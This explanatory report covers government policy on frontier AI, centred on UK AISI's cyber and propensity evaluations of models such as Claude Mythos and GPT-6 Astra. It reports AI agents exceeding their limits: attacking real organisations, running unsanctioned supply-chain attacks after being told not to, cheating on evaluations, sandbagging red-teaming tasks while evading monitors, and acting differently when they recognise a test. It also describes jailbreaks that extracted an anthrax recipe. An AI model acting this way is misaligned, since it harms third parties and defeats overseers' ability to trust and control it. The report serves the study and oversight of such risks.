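# Government strategies for frontier AI: pre-deployment testing, developer transparency and societal resilience

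## Frontier AI and the three aims of government policy

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of them are large language models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of text that can write, answer questions and program computers. With access to software tools, they can also act as "agents" that work through long tasks under little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build several of the best-known models. Because the frontier moves quickly, a fixed list of models in a law would soon be out of date. Legislators instead use criteria based on the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue, or the model's score in tests of some dangerous ability.

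Governments worry about these models partly because a model that finds software flaws can help both the engineers who fix them and the criminals who exploit them. They also worry that agents will take harmful actions nobody asked for. Policy on both concerns has settled on three aims. Pre-deployment testing means that a developer, a government or a third party evaluates a model before customers or the public get it. Developer transparency means that companies disclose what they know about their own systems, including what has gone wrong. Societal resilience is the ability of public services, firms and the public to prevent, withstand and recover from harm involving AI systems already in use.

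### From training to general release

A model's initial training run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The developer's staff then start using it, often well before customers do and sometimes with fewer restrictions. Outsiders usually learn of this internal deployment only if the company tells them.

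In the next stage, limited release, the developer gives access only to chosen customers, security firms or government testers. A model can stay at this stage for some time. Computer Weekly reported that Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from the public after the model uncovered thousands of vulnerabilities in common software. In a general release, which follows, the developer either keeps the weights and lets people use the model over the internet, or publishes the weights. Publishing them makes the model "open-weight", which means anyone can download it, alter it and run it on their own machines. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends that companies widen access gradually so that everyone else has time to prepare.

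Reporting rules for large training runs apply first. Pre-deployment tests belong between internal use and general release, incident reports can come from any stage, and resilience deals mostly with what happens after release. But some risks now emerge during development, according to *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's research body for frontier models. Tests just before release come too late to prevent harm of this kind. In July 2026 agents under test at OpenAI attacked the company Hugging Face, and another OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health-statistics website during training, an incident described in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

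### From "safety" to "security"

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on frontier risks. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain. President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 days before the summit. It required developers of the largest models to report training runs and safety-test results to the federal government. The US institute drafted guidelines on misuse. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024) welcomed them and asked for guidance on other risks.

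At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not bring below their own thresholds. Governments agreed to identify thresholds of unacceptable risk, and the campaign group ControlAI has since cited this promise in arguing for outright prohibitions.

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In February Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), with more emphasis on national security, as techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) explains. The US institute dropped "safety" from its name that June and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). National advantage had become the leading aim. Trump has made winning the AI race against China a priority,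 and CAISSI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). US policy still includes testing, since the later Executive Order 14409 provides for classified cyber tests and voluntary early access.

### Testing before release

The case for government testing starts from the developer's conflict of interest. A company that has paid for a training run gains from a quick launch and loses if the model is found to be dangerous. Its staff also choose which tests to run, how hard to probe the model and when to stop, so even an honest company may stop too soon. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess the risks. In a speech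 the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) cited a precedent from 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they had achieved little because the state lacked the means to enforce them. It then created a factory inspectorate, which began with four people for thousands of mills.

Release is also hard to undo. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but some users may already have got what they wanted from it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model. The US institute's 2024 draft guidance conceded that sharing weights limits a developer's options for monitoring and responding to misuse, and the Federation of American Scientists praised its candour on this point.

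One kind of evaluation, the capability test, measures what a model can do when pushed to do its best. Evaluators remove many of the public version's restrictions and set the model hard problems, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* describes. Officials can track the results over time. On AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, models succeeded less than 9 per cent of the time in 2023 and around 50 per cent in 2025, the year a model first completed an expert-level task, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

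A propensity test examines what a model tends to do without being asked. The evaluator might set an ordinary task, make a forbidden shortcut available and watch whether the model takes it. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that none of the models AISI had tested by December 2025 showed harmful spontaneous behaviour. But Eastern Eye reported that by August 2026 AISI's researchers had seen Anthropic's Mythos try to install malicious software and invent fake identities without specific instructions to do either.

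Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past the refusals, filters and account checks meant to prevent misuse of a model's dangerous abilities. Testers search for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round the model's rules. AISI's team found some way past every system it tested, but finding a universal jailbreak took minutes in an earlier generation of models and several hours in a later one, which the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology puts at a 40-fold improvement.

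It matters which of these a government has commissioned. A model with dangerous skills may be tolerable behind good safeguards on a company's servers but not as a download, since small teams can cheaply strip the safeguards from open weights. And a filter that stops a malicious customer may not help against an AI agent that breaks into a system without being told to.

A common criticism of tests is that they go out of date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) told US officials that no method can rule out a capability even after training, because new ways of prompting a model, new software around it and fine-tuning (a further round of training) all add to what it can do. This is correct, and it makes every reassuring result provisional. An alarming result stays valid for much longer, because once a model has broken into a network in a test, evaluators know it has that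 ability, and better tools will only make it more capable. A capability score is therefore best read as a minimum, and evaluators have to repeat the test when the tools improve.

A more awkward problem is how to act on the results, because AISI tests by agreement with developers and can neither approve nor ban a model. Westminster Brief records an exchange in which the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's model Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The minister replied that existing law already made some of those images illegal. That is a fair answer about punishment, but it does little to support the case that voluntary testing prevents harm.

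### What only the developer knows

An outside evaluator typically sees a nearly finished model for a short time and misses much of the useful evidence. Training records show what material the model learned from and whether it included the test questions. Earlier versions may have misbehaved in ways that later training covered up. Only the company knows which of its own systems an internal agent can reach, or how often an agent overstepped its limits and a monitor caught it in time. Because these near misses do no damage, they leave no evidence outside the company.

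Bernardi and colleagues order such evidence by when it becomes available. Before development, a government can learn about computing power and the registration of large training runs. Before deployment, it can get test results and "safety cases", structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. After deployment, it can get statistics on how people use the model and, later, reports of incidents. Earlier information gives everyone else more time to act on it.

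British ministers have recently emphasised incident reporting. Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how operators of essential services might report near misses, and that it would explore hardware for verifying developers' claims. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants developers to be open about what they know and to report incidents quickly. This is one of four "guardrails" he hopes to put before the G20, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

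Sceptics expect these policies to produce paperwork, since a company can publish a long safety framework that commits it to very little, and an agency can collect reports that nobody reads. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on establishment of reporting requirements*, a comment on a 2024 American reporting plan, offers a practical answer: officials should settle in advance who needs which information, tag groups of reports for particular recipients and, more ambitiously, run a clearing house that sorts reports before passing them on. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* observed that the success of a mandatory incident regime will depend partly on which organisations it covers and what counts as "frontier".

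Reports can be well sorted and still be false. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", and the warning applies equally to a developer's account of itself. Disclosure is useful when officials have the skill and access to check some of it, so the problem of the four factory inspectors applies here too.

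### Preparing for the models that get through

Even if every developer in one country accepted tests and reported honestly, dangerous models would still arrive. In practice, some developers will decline testing, and others work under foreign law. Thieves can also copy weights, and anyone can download open-weight models. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company began giving researchers access on request. They also note that costs are falling. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

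Freely downloadable models are only months behind the frontier. The AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Bernardi and colleagues offer a useful scheme for organising policy responses. They describe harm as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, and that use causes an initial harm and then a wider impact. Limits on models target the first two steps. Adaptation accepts that both will happen and addresses the later steps through avoidance, defence and remedy.

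The running example is a criminal who uses a model to write spear-phishing emails, messages tailored to trick particular employees into giving up access. To avoid the attack, a firm makes its staff's names and contact details harder to find, and the state makes punishment credible. To defend against emails that arrive anyway, the firm trains its staff, installs warning tools and gives very few people access to the most sensitive files. If the thief still gets in, remedy means reducing what the theft is worth, for instance by having planted false documents among the real ones. For a terrorist attack on a power grid, the corresponding measures are better detection of intruders (avoid), AI that finds and patches flaws (defend), and backup power for hospitals with rehearsed plans for restarting the grid (remedy). These measures are offered as illustrations, without a claim that any particular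 one is worth its cost.

They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep repeating a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. This cycle may be too slow for frontier AI. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were well understood, while open-weight models catch up with frontier models within months.

The political worry that resilience lets developers avoid responsibility is at least as serious. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* advocates resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risk, and warns that drastic interventions could make matters much worse. Some in industry like resilience because it need not mean strict regulation. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Infosecurity Magazine that building resilience "isn't about imposing heavy-handed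 regulation". The burden can also shift to people who had no say in building the models. After a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had enabled, Narayan advised citizens to open a second bank account, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*.

Bernardi and colleagues reply that adaptation complements limits on models. If limits become harder to enforce as more people can train capable systems, as they argue, governments have reason to add defences while keeping the limits that still work. When one company can fix a problem at the source, leaving thousands of hospitals and councils to deal with it would probably cost more.

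### How the aims depend on one another

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that the United States combine testing, disclosure and correction in a single procedure. A developer would prepare a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system, then notify a government agency of any incidents after deployment. The agency would help amend the developer's security and safety procedures. The notifications would allow the case to be corrected after release, since people outside the company would not otherwise learn that it had been wrong.

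Testing contributes to resilience mostly by giving people time to prepare. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a capability test of a new closed model also forecasts what anyone will be able to download later in the year. Software firms and hospitals can use those months to prepare if someone passes the results on to them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* would have one American body both test models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate the response to a crisis. Britain and Canada link testing and resilience more loosely in an October 2026 agreement that covers evaluation methods, information-sharing and lessons on domestic resilience, as The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* reports.

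Resilience allows for the tests being wrong, which they may well be. In a November 2026 letter to Burnham, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. A government without access to the models has even less warning. Britain, which has no major developer of its own, faced this problem in September 2026, when reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. AISI did get access to the latest generation, but Narayan cautioned in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence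 of any outcome".

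## How government evaluators test a model: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI published the results of its cyber tests that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The post gives no dates of access, but AISI later described the work as pre-deployment testing. In May, AISI reported results for a newer "checkpoint", a copy of the model saved later in development, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI's published figures therefore cover two versions of Mythos Preview.

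Anthropic limited the model to a small group of defensive partners under Project Glasswing, according to Airbus Protect (2026), a consultancy owned by Airbus. The partners were to use it to secure important software, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the initiative at more than $100 million. It also reports sceptics' argument that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. AISI's figures support the sceptics' comparison of the two models' skill. But AISI set out to measure ability, and the lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about what a model could do for an attacker who got round its safeguards.

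### Single tasks and a 32-step attack

AISI began with capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. Each task is a small, self-contained system with a weakness. The model must find and exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", so an evaluator can tell at once whether the model has succeeded. AISI has 95 of these tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

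The evaluators also limited how long the model could work by setting a budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier tiers and 50 million on the two harder ones. For the newest models, it averaged the results of five runs. On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

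AISI's later report on GPT-5.5 gave slightly different numbers for expert tasks in its advanced suite. Digital Watch lists 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview and 52.4 per cent for the older GPT-5.4. The order of the top two means very little, because the 2.8-point gap between them is smaller than the difference between Mythos Preview's own scores in the two reports. Their lead over GPT-5.4 is more substantial.

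Single tasks leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. An intruder has to carry out dozens of connected actions across several machines, remember what worked and recover from mistakes. AISI therefore built "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole operation. A model's results can differ between the two kinds of test. In its July comparison of open-weight and closed models, AISI found that one open-weight model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on single tasks, but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges.

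AISI obtained its main result on The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the set-up. The model works as an agent with a standard collection of security tools and has to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach the database, it must survey the network, steal credentials and move from one machine to another. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, and software condenses the record of earlier work when it grows too long for the model to handle. The designers grouped the steps into nine milestones to measure how far the model gets in runs it doesn't complete.

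Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. The newer checkpoint completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. In the same May post, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10, although its first report on that model had counted 2.

The simulated company was an easy target. It had no staff watching for intruders and lacked common defensive software. The model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, whereas a real security team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it partway through. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network, which a real attacker must first obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access, but was unsure whether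 it could attack well-defended ones.

The April version of the model could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI noted that this failure revealed little about the model's skill with industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

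### What ten attempts can establish

If every attempt has the same chance of success and none affects another, AISI's April result of 3 completions in 10 attempts makes 30 per cent the best single estimate of the model's success rate. With so few attempts, the range of plausible rates is wide, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. At the lower limit, a model would succeed three or more times in 2.5 per cent of ten-attempt tests. At the upper limit, it would succeed three or fewer times equally often.

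| Model on The Last Ones | Completed runs | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, May post | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The intervals overlap too much to conclude from completions alone that the newer checkpoint was better. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, the combined rate for their twenty runs, a gap of three or more completions between two sets of ten runs would occur by chance about 26 per cent of the time. The average number of steps is more informative because every run adds to it, whether or not the model finishes.

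How much this matters depends on what officials want to know. A single genuine completion is enough to show that a model can carry out such an attack under the conditions of the test, and AISI had three. Evaluators need far more runs to show that one model is twice as reliable as another, or that a new safeguard has halved the danger.

Reassuring results need the most runs. If a model behaves badly with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing no bad behaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest plausible value of *p* when no bad behaviour has been seen, which is close to 3/*n* for small *p*. Claude Opus 4.6 had not completed The Last Ones in any of its ten runs, so by this rule its true success rate could have been as high as 30 per cent (the exact calculation gives 26). If a behaviour doesn't appear in a hundred runs, its true rate could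 still be as high as about 3 per cent.

Lowering the limit to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs. A median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a later, harder AISI range cost $168, so 3,000 runs would cost roughly half a million dollars. Even a rate of one in a thousand might be too high for a widely used product, because an agent given a million tasks a day would do something harmful about a thousand times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use, and extra runs don't correct for any differences.

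### Tests that models outgrow

AISI also uses its single tasks to track progress over time. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, which it calls the model's "time horizon". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time, measured from late 2024, was 4.7 months, which is an almost sixfold increase each year.

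Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster trend. The 4.7-month estimate depends little on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gives estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from software tasks run by METR, a non-profit research group. The human completion times are less certain because AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

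The suite also had few difficult tasks left. Only six were estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens. With no limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. It kept the limit to compare models over the years, and accepted that the scores would understate what the newest ones could do. That is a sensible choice for a government planning ahead, but officials deciding whether a particular model is safe to release would need the unrestricted result.

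AISI responded by building harder tests. It spent five months on a range called Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The simulated company had three separately administered groups of Windows machines, a dedicated workstation for its administrators and automated protection on its computers. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

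On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run lost to an infrastructure fault. The 3/*n* rule also applies when every run succeeds, so 12 out of 12 is compatible with a failure rate of up to about a quarter, but it is still a far more decisive result than 3 in 10.

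AISI itself reported most of the serious qualifications to this result. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the evaluators had switched off the models' safeguards and that no security team, human or automated, responded to the intrusion. The machines lacked the latest security updates, and one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. So the test does not show that either model could have entered the network from outside. The router mistake probably does not explain the difference between the models, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol would have had the same advantage if it faced the same set-up.

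Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network might still be more secure than many real ones. Tests by Irregular, a private company, suggest a rough upper limit on what models can do. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes attacks on current commercial software and hardware, again with no planted weakness, in which the model solved none of the top-tier challenges. The two findings are compatible, because a model can be good at exploiting the way a company has connected and configured its systems and still fail against the best-protected individual products.

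### Getting a model's best performance, and its latest version

A model's capability score depends on "elicitation", the evaluators' term for the work of drawing out its full ability with good instructions, suitable tools and enough computing time. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless.

The token limit has a large effect on results. On The Last Ones, models were still making progress when they reached 100 million tokens, and AISI found that recent models gained the most from higher limits. A fixed limit therefore understates the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones, and makes progress look slower than it is. AISI partly addresses this by publishing its limits and plotting scores against tokens used, so readers can see whether scores have levelled off. Its evaluators also said that the Astra models' capabilities "likely exceed" what they had reported.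 They did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is a common way for criminals to use such tools.

A larger budget does not help if the model deliberately underperforms, which evaluators call "sandbagging". Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that the model had underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. AISI had compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an "auditing game" published in December 2025, but the OpenAI episode suggests that detection in practice remains poor. The possibility of sandbagging is mainly a reason to doubt a model's failures, not successes such as breaking into Zero Energy in twelve out of twelve attempts.

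Successes can also mislead, because models sometimes cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cyber evaluations. It defines cheating as reaching the goal through an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted it in 12.6 per cent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A flag obtained this way may not demonstrate the skill the task was meant to measure. Evaluators can catch cheating by reading the transcript, the full record of what an agent did. AISI has released open-source software to make long transcripts easier to check.

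Evaluators may have very little time for reading. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model in the middle of the month, Diario TI reported. The median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours. With GPT-6 Astra, the median was 42.6 hours, almost half of a four-day window. Evaluators can run many copies at once, but in so short a time they cannot easily study a strange result, then design and run a new test around it.

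Evaluators can best deal with short access by preparing in advance. AISI had built the range before the model arrived, and it has a tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise. Preparation works well for questions the evaluators have thought of beforehand. But AISI's review had missed the router error, and a short test leaves little time to find and fix such a mistake. AISI published its findings on 1 December, after customers already had the model.

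The version that evaluators test may not be the version people end up using. AISI drew this lesson from the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, noting that large gains in capability "do not always require new model releases". The rise from 3 completions to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence for this, for the reasons given above. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to do, and that is stronger evidence. Evaluators can test again, as AISI did, but because AISI tests by agreement with developers, it can do so only when a company supplies the new version.

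### What a model does without being told

AISI's September 2026 study of GPT-6 Astra was a propensity test, and counted attacks that nobody had instructed the model to make.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents under test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. The evaluators had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see the models' full capabilities. They later identified Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the model that had pursued a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people will install.

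To study this behaviour safely, AISI ran a cyber evaluation of pre-release GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment. It used a tool called Petri, in which other language models generate the responses that real computers and people would give, so the model's actions have no effect outside the simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the evaluators also turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt.

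GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Some attacks involved deceiving simulated software developers. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked others, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

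GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither older model ever did, so in this respect it was less reckless than they were. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A firm refusal might have stopped some of the attacks. A company that leaves agents running overnight with a similar automatic message could have the same problem.

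The 29.2 per cent figure applies only to these scenarios, which AISI modelled on earlier incidents, and does not measure how often the model would attack someone during ordinary tasks. OpenAI took a more favourable overall view in its system card, reporting that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true if Astra behaves better across a broad set of situations but worse in this one. The narrower result is probably more useful to a government because it concerns a kind of attack that agents have already carried out on real targets.

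### Models that recognise a test

The main limitation of the Astra study, according to AISI, is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might attack more freely because it reasonably assumes that nothing in the scenario is real. The error is hard to correct for because evaluators do not know whether to adjust the rate up or down.

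Agents can learn a lot about where they are running. In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its research platform. AISI reported that, despite its initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being evaluated.

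One response is to read the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before acting, for signs that it suspects a test. This method may become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, though mostly in tests that instructed them to try. It had seen no evidence of the models hiding their reasoning in seemingly unrelated text.

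Evaluators can also make tests more realistic, but this can put the public at risk. The agents in AISI's July incident had access to the open internet and used it against real people. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off and the Astra propensity test entirely in simulation. These precautions protect the public but probably give a model more clues that it is being tested.

AISI's strongest reply is to compare simulated behaviour with what models have done elsewhere. Based on its review of the Astra transcripts and on the earlier incidents, AISI concluded that the model could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. But this comparison works only for kinds of misconduct that someone has already seen. AISI calls finding failures that no previous model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

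## United Kingdom: testing by agreement with developers

British law does not require AI developers to show the government a model before release. The most important models come from American companies, including London-based Google DeepMind, which is American-owned. AISI has still tested many of the leading models before release because the developers agreed to let it.

The arrangement grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. He announced the AI Safety Institute that November. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that the state should do testing itself because some tests require very sensitive knowledge,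 such as what a useful answer about a weapon would look like, and only a government can run them. Ministers also needed to understand the technology better before they could regulate it well.

### Staff and money

AISI is a research directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Its subjects include cyber misuse, criminal misuse and "dual-use science", meaning scientific skills that could help either a laboratory or a weapons programme. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its staff would not look into freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias, because they were scientists and not politicians (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

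By October 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical specialists, Narayan told Parliament. It has recruited from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, although it pays less than the private sector. Xander Davies, who heads one of its red teams, joined from Harvard instead of taking a job in San Francisco.

The government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, and the institute's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. At the May 2026 exchange rate, that is about $88 million, eight to nine times the $10 million a year that its US counterpart gets. This comparison leaves out any spending on model testing by other parts of the US federal government. On 24 October the government announced a further £120 million for AISI as part of its budget package, The Straits Times reported, without saying what period the money would cover.

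### What each side gets

Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations the public never sees and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The researchers also looked for ways around Anthropic's safeguards, using early versions of them and data from its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic changed its safeguards in response to their findings.

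The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a fuller text of the article in The Star, describes such a test. Four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients needed to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it supplied a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. After a test, the team tells the company what it found, and the company tries to fix the problem and reports back.

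This exchange explains much of why developers take part. Skilled attackers with access to government knowledge about weapons and hacking test their products, and the developers get the results while they can still make changes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's early testing with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The companies also have a political reason to keep the arrangement working. According to IT Pro's *Reports*, Narayan said in August 2026 that the government would look at regulation to force testing if that became the right way to protect the public. The developers' self-interest makes their cooperation more durable than goodwill alone would.

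AISI publishes some of its results and passes others privately to developers and Britain's security agencies. Its publications include studies of particular models and a regular Frontier AI Trends Report, which the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology says is not meant to make policy recommendations. AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview only six days after Anthropic announced the model.

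The developer alone decides whether to release a model. After hearing from AISI, it can delay the launch, strengthen the safeguards or go ahead unchanged. Parliament sees little of these exchanges. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI. It waited almost two months for a reply, which offered a date when its members would be away. In a letter to de Zoete, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The minister answers to Parliament for AISI's work, but it is AISI's staff who know what a developer did or did not hand over.

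### The access dispute of 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off foreign users. On 12 June the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The department cited a national security concern without saying what it was, and officials later described the problem as a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The department and the company then took eighteen days to negotiate a settlement, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

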